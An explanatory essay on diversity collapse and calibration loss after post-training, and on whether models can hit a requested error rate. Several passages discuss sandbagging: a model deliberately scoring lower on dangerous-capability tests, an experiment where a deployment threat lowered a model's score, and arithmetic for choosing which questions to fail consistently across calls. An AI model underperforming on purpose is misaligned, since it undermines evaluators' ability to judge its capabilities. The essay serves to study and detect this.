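# Output diversity loss after preference tuning and matching a target error rate

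## What hitting a target error rate asks of a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further to be helpful and accurate, which also makes its answers to any one prompt less varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put the same survey question to the same imagined respondent fifty times. More than half of the question-and-respondent pairs produced the same answer every time.

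Loss of variety in a model's answers is usually not a problem. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru, for example, wants the same answer every time. The loss starts to matter when the user sets a target error rate, the share of questions the model should answer wrongly. A developer of teaching software may want a simulated student, a model that answers as a learner with limited knowledge, to get 30 per cent of a fractions test wrong. A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model that can answer 95 per cent of a test on dangerous chemistry could deliberately score 60 per cent, because if it can, a low score is no longer good evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

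### From text prediction to an assistant

The probabilities come from raw scores called logits. If the logits of the two most likely tokens differ by g (the logit gap), the odds between them are e^(g/T) to 1, where T is the temperature, a setting that users can often change. At T = 1, a gap of 0.85 gives odds of 70 to 30, and a gap of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1. Raising the temperature brings the odds closer to even, while lowering it increasingly favors the top token, until at T = 0 the program always takes that token.

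Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to restore variety. Doubling it turns the gap of 5 into odds of 12 to 1, still far from 70 to 30, and also makes every other choice in the answer more random, including choices between sense and nonsense. Jang and colleagues measured gaps above 14 in OpenAI's GPT-4o on some requests for a random choice, which means odds of more than a million to one.

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, and post-training is all the training that follows. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the post-training of the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a checkpoint from every stage. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns to reproduce about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by two other models. Next, it learns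 from about 200,000 pairs of answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, with a reward for answers that pass an automatic check.

DPO is one form of preference tuning. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to people's judgements of which answer is better, then trains the language model to earn a high reward.

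Collapse happens when a model concentrates its answers to one prompt on a single answer or a few, and the user wanted more variety. Karouzos and colleagues separate two changes that reduce variety during post-training: the model stops giving wrong answers, and it gives a narrower range of right ones. Losing the wrong answers is an improvement for most purposes, but it is the change that causes problems for someone who wants the model to miss 30 questions in 100.

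### Obeying and choosing

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. In calibrated sandbagging, the model aims for a particular score or for the level of a particular weaker answerer. "Calibrated" here means that the model's output probabilities match a target distribution, as in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026). The more familiar meaning in this field is that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a model could be very good at one kind of calibration but very bad at the other.

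Much of the evidence on sandbagging comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to underperform, or trained it to. These experiments show what a model can do (capability), but provide little evidence about what it tends to do when nobody has asked (propensity). *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), raises this objection to a widely cited sandbagging experiment. In that experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might give away dangerous information. The same model answered correctly under control instructions, so the instruction to answer wrongly lowered its score. As the critique notes, this result does not rule out the mundane hypothesis that models tend to do what users tell them.

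Summerfield and colleagues also describe a less direct set-up, in which the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and included a statement that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower with this statement than without it. The prompt contained no instruction to fail, but it supplied both the goal and the reason for failing.

The critique seems right, but it barely affects the study of target error rates, where the question is whether a model can hit a given rate at all. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) take the same precaution in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* They use "playing dumb" to mean a low score with an unnatural pattern of mistakes, without making any claim about intent.

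### Two ways to score 70 out of 100

Let p_i be the chance that the model answers question i correctly. With one point for each right answer, the expected percentage score is 100 times the mean of the p_i. When the model answers in a single token, an evaluator can read p_i from the next-token probabilities, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing from the AI company Anthropic. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the evaluator has to estimate p_i by asking the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of correct answers.

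The actual score scatters around the expected one. If the answers are independent of each other, the variance of the number right is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, a review of the distribution that such a count follows, give the same quantity in a more revealing form:

variance = n·p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)²

Here n is the number of questions and p̄ is the average of the p_i. For 100 questions and an average of 0.7, the first term is 21. Differences among the p_i subtract from this, so the scatter is widest when the p_i are all equal.

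A model can aim for a score of 70 in two extreme ways. With random errors, it answers every question wrongly with probability 0.3, so every p_i is 0.7. The variance is the full 21, and the standard deviation is about 4.6 questions. About 95% of runs will score between 61 and 79, and fewer than 10% will score exactly 70. With chosen errors, the model always passes the same 70 questions and fails the other 30. Every p_i is then 1 or 0 and the subtracted term is 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21, so the variance is zero and the score is always 70.

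The test has to be run several times to tell the two cases apart, because both can give a score of 70 on a single run. A question with p_i = 0.7 has only about a 3 per cent chance of being answered correctly in all of ten runs.

To make random errors, a model must be able to give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Base models do this by default. Karouzos and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the Olmo 3 base model is right on 56 per cent of attempts, but solves well over 90 per cent of the problems at least once in sixteen attempts. Its p_i therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1 on a large share of the problems. The finished reasoning model is right 93 per cent of the time. Collapse drives each p_i towards 0 or 1, and a collapsed model cannot make random errors at a rate of 30 per cent, even when prompted to.

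A model that always gives the same answer to a given question can still score 70 on a 100-question test by getting 30 particular questions wrong. It needs a rule for choosing them that works across separate calls, because many tests put one question in each call and the model has no memory of the others. (The task is much easier if all 100 questions arrive in one prompt, since the model can keep count of its wrong answers.) "Get the geometry questions wrong" works across separate calls, but it yields 70 only if geometry makes up 30 per cent of the test. "Get the hard ones wrong" requires the model to set a difficulty cutoff without seeing the whole test. A rule that ignores content would do better. For example, failing every question whose letter count ends in 1, 2 or 3 would pick out about 30 per cent of almost any test, though the model would have to count carefully.

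With a content-blind rule, some of the scatter returns. The number of questions the rule picks out varies between fresh sets of 100 with the same standard deviation of about 4.6, and the score stays the same only when the same test is repeated. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part due to which questions are on the test and a part due to randomness in the answers. A fixed rule moves variance from the second part to the first.

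Loss of variety might even help when a model chooses its errors. The rule for choosing them has to be the same in every call, and a model that strongly favours one rule would pick it each time. This is a guess from the arithmetic and would need an experiment to test it.

### A weak answerer and its collapsed copy

Many requests ask a model to answer as a ten-year-old or a smaller model would, without giving an error rate. Suppose the weaker answerer's probability of answering correctly is p = 0.95 on each of 50 easy questions and p = 0.45 on each of 50 hard ones. Its expected score is 47.5 points on the easy half and 22.5 on the hard half, for a total of 70, with a standard deviation of 3.8.

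An imitator that can correctly state all one hundred of this answerer's probabilities, but always produces the likelier outcome, scores 50. It passes every easy question and fails every hard one, because the probability of failure on a hard question is 0.55. If the weak answerer instead had p = 0.7 on every question, its average would still be 70, but the imitator would score 100 because a right answer would always be the likelier outcome.

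An imitator of this kind gets a score equal to the share of questions on which the weaker answerer's p_i exceeds one half. That share can be above, below or equal to the true average, so collapse can raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Miller makes the same point when warning against testing models at temperature zero. If the chances of a right answer on a true/false test are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean score is 2/3, and at temperature zero it becomes 3/4. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean stays at 1/2 and only the variance changes.

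Real weak answerers can be just as lopsided. Gan and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, as their weak reference, and it answered 73 per cent of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions correctly. They then excluded questions whose difficulty they could not estimate and divided the rest into easy, middle and hard thirds, on which the model scored 83, 87 and 15 per cent. If every question within a third had the same p_i, an imitator that produced the likelier outcome on each question would score 67 per cent overall, compared with the small model's 62. So the distortion can be modest when the weaker answerer is fairly predictable.

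The earlier example treated each outcome as either right or wrong, but on a multiple-choice question a model gives a particular answer. Suppose the weak answerer picks the right option on a hard question with probability 0.45 and the three wrong options with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. It is more likely to be wrong than right, but its most likely single answer is the right one. An imitator that always gives the most likely answer would get this question right. If all the hard questions were like this one, it would score 100, not the 50 calculated earlier. It would score 50 only if the wrong answers were concentrated enough on one option to make that option more likely than the right one. Predicting how collapse changes a score therefore requires the answerer's full error profile, meaning how often it gets each question wrong and which wrong answers it gives.

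### Measuring the match

For a low score to be believable, Gan and colleagues require the model to reach the target, lose accuracy on the questions that a weaker model finds hard, and make mistakes that are distributed like the weaker model's. Researchers measure these in several ways, and the results differ more than one might expect.

The simplest measure is the error in the overall score, which is the absolute difference between the score requested and the score achieved. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that normally got 97 per cent of their reasoning questions right, to answer at 60 per cent of its ability, which would be a score of about 58. It scored 98, which was 40 points too high. When asked for 40 per cent of its ability, a score of about 39, it scored 22, which was 16 points too low. Taking the absolute difference stops misses in opposite directions from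 cancelling. Neither miss is noise, because random errors alone would move a score on this 250-question test by about three points.

Total variation distance compares two whole distributions by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the target is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and the model gives A every time, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Some studies instead report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms but is 0.17 for this pair. Both measures are above zero even for two samples from the same source, if the samples are small. To account for this, Gan and colleagues split one model's answers in half and measure the divergence between the halves, which gives them a noise level to compare against.

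The distance depends on whether it is measured over the whole test or on each question. Random errors with p = 0.7 match the weak answerer's total exactly, so the distance between their overall shares of right and wrong answers is zero, but they are 0.25 apart on every question.

For agreement on which questions two answerers miss, the standard measure is error consistency, from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. They built it to compare people with image-recognition networks, and found that the two could be almost unrelated in which pictures they got wrong. The calculation starts from the observed overlap, the share of questions that both answerers get right or both get wrong. Two accurate answerers will overlap a good deal by luck, so the measure subtracts the overlap expected by chance, which for accuracies a and b is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and divides by the most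 that could remain:

κ = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

Suppose two answerers each get 70 of 100 questions right. By chance alone, they would be expected to both be right or both be wrong on 58 of them. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1 if they fail the same 30 questions and −0.43 if they fail entirely different ones, although their overall scores are equal in both cases.

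Applying the measures to the weak answerer of the worked example gives the following, with every value computed from the stated probabilities.

| Answerer compared with the weak answerer | Expected score | Standard deviation | Total variation distance, averaged over questions | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak answerer itself, on a second run | 70 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Random errors, p = 0.7 throughout | 70 | 4.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
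| Chosen errors, failing 30 of the hard questions | 70 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| The likelier outcome every time | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last column shows that a flawless copy of the weak answerer gets an error consistency of only 0.30, because the weak answerer does not agree with itself from one run to the next on the hard questions. The collapsed imitator gets 0.50, even though it misses the total by 20 points. High error consistency therefore does not prove that an imitation is faithful, and a fair comparison needs to take into account how often the target agrees with itself. Studies that have only one set of answers from each pupil or model cannot measure this.

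Error consistency also has limits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy caps its value. If one answerer is 50 per cent accurate and another is 70 per cent accurate, their error consistency can be at most 0.6, even if the weaker one fails on every question the stronger one does. If exactly one of the two is perfect, the value is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined because there are no errors. A model that ignores the request and gets everything right will therefore have an error consistency of 0 with any imperfect target, which adds no information beyond its accuracy score.

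Two models that get the same questions wrong may still give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two models as agreeing perfectly if both are always wrong, even in different ways. Their replacement, CAPA, multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and corrects for chance much as κ does. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, models picking at random among the wrong answers would match one third of the time. The average across 71 models on a public leaderboard was about 60 per cent.

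That high figure complicates any claim of imitation. If a strong model posing as a weak one shares 60 per cent of its wrong answers, that may be no more than any two language models share, so the useful comparison is with how often unrelated models agree with the same target. Collapse also inflates this measure. On the hard question with wrong options at 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, two runs of the weak answerer that both go wrong will pick the same wrong option 37 per cent of the time, while an imitator that always makes the most popular mistake will match it 45 per cent of the time. Total variation distance does detect the missing variety, which is a good reason to report it alongside any measure of agreement.

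A model that can estimate how hard questions are may still not predict which mistakes people make on them. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated students estimated the difficulty of school mathematics questions well, with correlations of up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 with the real difficulty for grades 4, 8 and 12. However, they did not reliably predict which wrong option real students favoured.

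### Three explanations for a miss

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils averaged 68.7 per cent on a set of test questions. Models told to play the pupils scored close to perfect, and the most capable ones approached 98 per cent. Random guessing came closer to the pupils' scores than the models did. Several different causes could produce a result like this.

Collapse is one possible reason a model misses the target. If the pupils' chance of a right answer is above one half on nearly every question, a model that always gives the likelier outcome will score near 100 even with an accurate picture of the pupils. But collapse is an incomplete explanation, because it prevents only random errors. The model could still choose which questions to fail, so a full explanation must also cover why it did not find a rule for choosing them, or did not stick to one.

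A model may also refuse to give wrong answers, either openly, saying it should be accurate, or by claiming not to know something it can answer. If the grader drops unanswered questions, the remaining answers may be nearly all correct and the score too high. If the grader counts blanks as wrong, a model that refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers the rest correctly will hit a target score of 70% without giving any wrong answers. Studies of target error rates should therefore report refusals separately.

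The remaining explanation, inability, covers two gaps in knowledge. One is that the model may not know the right answers. This rules out target scores above its own level, but it also makes low targets harder to hit, because the model has to recognise the right option to avoid it reliably. On four-option questions, a model with no idea of the answers still gets about a quarter of them right by chance. In the question set of Gan and colleagues, D is the least common correct answer, at 23.7 per cent of questions, so any strategy that chooses options without regard to which are right has an expected score of at least 23.7 per cent.

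The other gap is in predicting how the weaker answerer would err. A model can do fractions perfectly and still fail to predict that many children add the denominators. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) compared how well models solved mathematics questions with how well they produced the answer a particular student would give. Every model did much worse at the student's answer, with one falling from 92.4 per cent to 66.3 and another from 74.1 to 40.6. This gap matters a great deal when imitating a ten-year-old, but not when the goal is only to get 30 wrong answers out of 100, since any wrong answers will do. Restoring variety would not close it, because a model that samples freely from a mistaken picture of the child will make varied mistakes that differ from the child's.

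## How post-training narrows what a model says

Both the objective that developers optimise in post-training and the examples they train on could cause collapse. The objective is easier to analyse because the optimum for the stages that use rewards has a one-line formula, which we can use to calculate how much probability a wrong answer should keep.

### The optimum of a penalised reward

In RLHF, the language model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. With no other constraint it could drift into text that scores well and makes little sense, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the log of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y) is the tuned model's probability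 of giving it and π_base(y) is the starting model's, then training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π_base(y)]

The weight β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the starting model. Notation for this weight varies between papers, so here β always means the number that multiplies the KL divergence, as in this formula. In the simplest case, the starting model is the base model. More often, developers do supervised fine-tuning first and measure the penalty from the fine-tuned model.

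To find the best π, define a candidate

π*(y) = π_base(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting into J makes π_base cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. In words, the tuned probability is proportional to the base probability times e^(reward/β). DPO skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum. For any two answers a and b, it follows that

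tuned log-odds = base log-odds + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Suppose a base model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and a wrong one 30 per cent, the right answer earns 0.5 more reward, and β = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148, which raises them from 70:30 to about 346:1. The wrong answer's share falls to about 0.3 per cent. At β = 1 it would fall only to 21 per cent. The wrong answer nearly disappears because the difference in reward is divided by a small β. The penalty does not remove it, since the odds would stay at 70:30 for any β if the two answers earned the same reward.

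The formula also shows why no single temperature can reverse the change on every question. Training adds a constant to the log-odds, and temperature divides the whole sum. In the example, a temperature of about 6.9 restores the odds to 70:30. On an easier question, where the base model was right 95 per cent of the time, the same reward gap and temperature make the tuned model right 76 per cent of the time.

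### How a majority preference grows

The rewards come from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward models usually model the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b as 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), which makes the reward gap equal to the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0.5 means that 62 per cent of raters prefer the answer with the higher reward. In the example, a majority of 62 to 38 was enough to cut the probability of the wrong answer from 30 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

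Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. At the optimum of RLHF or DPO, the odds between them are the starting odds times [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the starting odds are even and β is 0.1, the preference odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10, about a million to 1, and the model gives the minority's answer 0.0001 per cent of the time. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into one term for variety and one for closeness to the starting model, so developers can lower the exponent to 1 without changing the closeness term.

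Amplifying the majority's preference is often desirable. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, raising a preference to a high power filters out the noise, as a majority vote would. On a factual question, nearly every user is better off if the model ignores the minority who preferred the wrong answer.

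The formula describes an optimum, but real training may stop well short of it, or there may be no optimum to reach. DPO treats a pair of answers that one rater has judged once as a unanimous preference. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alignment Paradox* that the loss on such a pair keeps widening the gap between the two answers, however large it already is. When they trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, for ten passes over the same preference data, the average logit gap at the first token of its factual answers rose from 3.6 to 4.5, and its accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 per cent. When they capped the gap in the DPO loss, accuracy stayed at 47.6 per cent. The narrowing therefore depends on how long training lasts as well as on β.

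### Rewards score one response at a time

None of this concerns a request for an error rate. The argument that follows extends the formula to such a request by inference.

Suppose a prompt contains one test question and an instruction to get about 30 per cent of questions like it wrong. The user wants that error rate across many calls, but the reward depends on only one prompt and one response. Either a right or a wrong answer is consistent with the instruction, so an ideal grader would reward both equally, and training would leave the odds of a wrong answer where the starting model had them.

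A real grader would have to be almost perfectly indifferent between right and wrong answers to keep the error rate roughly unchanged. If the starting model errs 30 per cent of the time on this prompt and β = 0.1, its error rate stays between 20 and 40 per cent only if the reward gap in favour of the right answer lies between −0.044 and 0.054, which means that between 49 and 51 per cent of raters prefer the right answer. If 62 per cent prefer it, the error rate falls to 0.3 per cent. If 62 per cent prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because an error looks more obedient, the error rate rises to 98 per cent.

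Removing the KL penalty makes matters worse in theory. The expected reward is then a straight-line function of the probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the best answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even equally good answers collapse into one. In their simplified model of training, the log-odds between answers a and b change at the rate

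p_a·A_a − p_b·A_b

where p is an answer's current probability and A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. If two answers are equally good and a worse one is still in play, both have the same positive advantage, and whichever is already more common gains ground faster.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the problem when they call collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and training doesn't change the model. With a KL penalty in the objective, the optimum keeps equally rewarded answers at their starting odds relative to one another. Their remedy, which is more useful for matching a target error rate, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and divides each one's reward by how common that response is in the group. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards,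 so a reward of 0.7 for the right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one would in principle hold the error rate at 30 per cent. On a grid with several equally good goals, the remedy cut the distance between the learned and target distributions from 0.028 to 0.003. They also tried it on puzzles with many valid answers and on molecule design, but not on prompts that specify a target error rate.

Developers rarely train on requests for a given error rate, so the inference assumes that the effect carries over from ordinary prompts, where graders nearly always prefer the right answer. The formula does not show whether it does. The inference also does not apply when all 100 questions arrive in one prompt, because a grader can then count the errors in a single response. If the inference is right, models should come closer to a target error rate when the questions share one long prompt than when they are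 asked in separate calls.

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, so a model trained on 70 right answers for every 30 wrong ones should learn to produce that mix. Variety should therefore survive fine-tuning on varied examples and shrink during DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

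Karouzos and colleagues tracked how varied Olmo 3's answers were throughout post-training. They compared 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from arithmetic and programming to summaries, stories and contested moral questions. One checkpoint is the base model. Three come from the Think lineage, which learns to reason at length before answering, and three from the Instruct lineage, which answers directly. Both lineages went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six come from the RL-Zero lineage, in which the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

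For each prompt, the researchers drew sixteen answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning before the final response. Their main measure turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the cosine distance between pairs. Identical answers score 0. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
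|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The score fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. A related measure, the effective number of different answers among the sixteen, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On a story-writing task, however, the Think model's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a reader looking for repeated phrases could miss the narrower range of meaning.

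These results go against the prediction. The largest loss of diversity came at a stage that uses no rewards, and the models that learned from rewards alone lost the least, even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. RL-Zero's small loss cannot be explained just by its rewards having little effect. Its six models did score close to the base model on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, with 50 to 61 per cent of attempts correct against 56 per cent. But one of them, which trained for longer on programming, reached 66 per cent on a set of coding problems where the base model had managed less than 20. Its answers as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's, although its correct programs became more alike.

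On some tasks the rewards do seem to matter. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 per cent of the base score, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 per cent, its largest reduction on any task in the Think or Instruct lineage. DPO removed more than 37 per cent from the Instruct model on six other tasks, including 63 per cent on one that involves predicting a program's output. The kind of reward also made a difference within RL-Zero. The model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety, and the one given pass-or-fail rewards for programs kept 88 per cent.

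Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to training data. The Think model learned from solutions by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost variety on every task, from 45 per cent on instruction following to 80 per cent on one set of news summaries. The Instruct model drew on a wider range of sources, including several generations of OpenAI's models. Its developers started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it further, so the Instruct model's figure of −38 per cent reflects a larger loss followed by a partial recovery. The further training restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety, which shows that fine-tuning can also widen a model's outputs.

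The two lineages' data differ in more than the number of sources. The Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning and add tasks such as calling software tools. Retraining a collapsed model may also restore some variety whatever the data. An experiment that varied only the number of teachers would settle the question. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits the theory of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that matches the frequencies in a narrow set of examples will itself be narrow. Both lineages ended with about the same amount of variety, so broader data may have mostly delayed the loss rather than prevented it.

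Reasoning before answering does not explain the collapse either, at least in mathematics. When the researchers made the Think model skip its reasoning, its variety on GSM8K stayed at 0.05, while its accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that changing the format at the time of use cannot undo it. But in their results for the three summarisation tasks, variety rose when the model skipped its reasoning, and on one of them it reached 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries were also much worse, so some of that variety probably comes from failed summaries.

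### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

On the six tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice, once among all sixteen answers and once among only the correct ones. If post-training only removed wrong answers, the second figure would stay the same, so any fall in it means that the correct answers have become more alike. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model, and the last column divides the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

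| Task | Variety among all answers | Variety among correct answers | Share of the fall that is narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
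| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The study's text gives somewhat lower shares for mathematics (57 to 64 per cent) and instruction following (83 per cent), and a much lower share for MBPP (38 per cent). The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the study's published averages, which imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, and it may be the share of removed errors, mislabelled. All the shares are rough because the comparison among correct answers covers only prompts with at least two correct answers, which for the base model are mostly the easier prompts.

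When post-training removes a model's errors, the model has fewer to draw on when asked to imitate them. A user who wants 30 per cent of GSM8K answers to be wrong could get that from the base model by accepting most of its mistakes. With the Think model, the user would need a prompt that brings back errors that training made rare.

Many of the errors lost in post-training were slips, meaning wrong answers to problems the base model usually gets right. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent, but the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Slips could supply random errors, but they would be less useful for imitating a child, whose mistakes follow from particular misconceptions. The figures also cover only attempts to answer correctly. A prompt that asks for mistakes would change the probabilities of the answers, and the study did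 not include one.

Collapse can also make a model repeat a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the share of questions for which at least one of sixteen answers was right fell from 28.5 per cent in the base model to 19.3 per cent in Think. Voting made all the models less accurate on these questions, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

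### Calibration before and after RLHF

How much a model's answers vary in meaning is an indirect guide to its error rate, because two worked solutions can differ in every sentence and still reach the same number. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is a more direct guide, because a well-calibrated model's probabilities help identify the questions it is likely to get wrong.

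The best-known evidence that RLHF damages calibration is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) recount the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF harm this calibration even when they improve accuracy. Developers have since stopped publishing the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine later models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. The GPT-4 result is therefore not a measurement of any current commercial model.

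Independent researchers have continued the work on open models. In the largest study, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations. They sampled fifty answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even small ones, but many post-trained models were poorly calibrated and usually overconfident.

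The study also compared three stages of one model, Mistral-7B. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version after DPO was much worse. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. If a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent, it could lower its prediction loss by giving its top answers somewhat less probability. Ordinary training should find such a simple correction. This explanation covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which both use this loss. DPO and reinforcement learning don't use it, so nothing in them brings confidence back in line with accuracy.

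*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a study of error detection, makes a more controlled comparison by training Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been post-trained, on identical data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO set-up was close to the worst case for amplification, because β was only 0.05 and every pair in the classification tasks set the correct label against a random incorrect one, which amounts to a unanimous preference.

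The inference about single-response rewards therefore doesn't explain the loss of variety in general, but it explains calibration better. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning on narrow data made the answers alike. In the Mistral and Qwen comparisons, reward-based training raised the model's confidence in an answer above its accuracy. The argument depends on this second effect, but overconfidence doesn't directly measure how well a model matches a requested error rate. A closer test would ask a model for draws at a stated rate after each stage of training, as researchers have done with OLMo 2.

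The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Huang and colleagues recorded the probabilities that models from two open families assigned to possible first tokens of the answers to 22,267 factual questions. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, and the third column gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Model and stage | Entropy (nats) | Equally likely tokens | Logit gap |
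|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.6 | 38 | 1.3 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 2.8 | 17 | 1.5 |
| after DPO | 2.2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 1.9 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3.1 | 23 | 1.6 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 2.0 | 7 | 1.5 |
| after DPO | 0.7 | 2 | 3.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the entropy a lot in both families but hardly changed the logit gap. Some of the drop in entropy may come from the model starting its answers in a more uniform way, which would not affect whether they are right. DPO widened the gap by 0.3 in one family and 2.4 in the other. Both increases are well below the 5 added in the worked example, as expected if the preference data rarely covered these questions. The difference between the two families suggests that the training recipe matters a lot.

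The exact values are uncertain because the study's tables list 38, 63 or 23 confident errors for the base Llama model on what should be the same questions. In every version, though, confident errors are many times more common after post-training. The change is mostly in the weights, since the tuned models still made several times as many of these errors when the researchers removed the chat formatting and gave them bare questions to complete.

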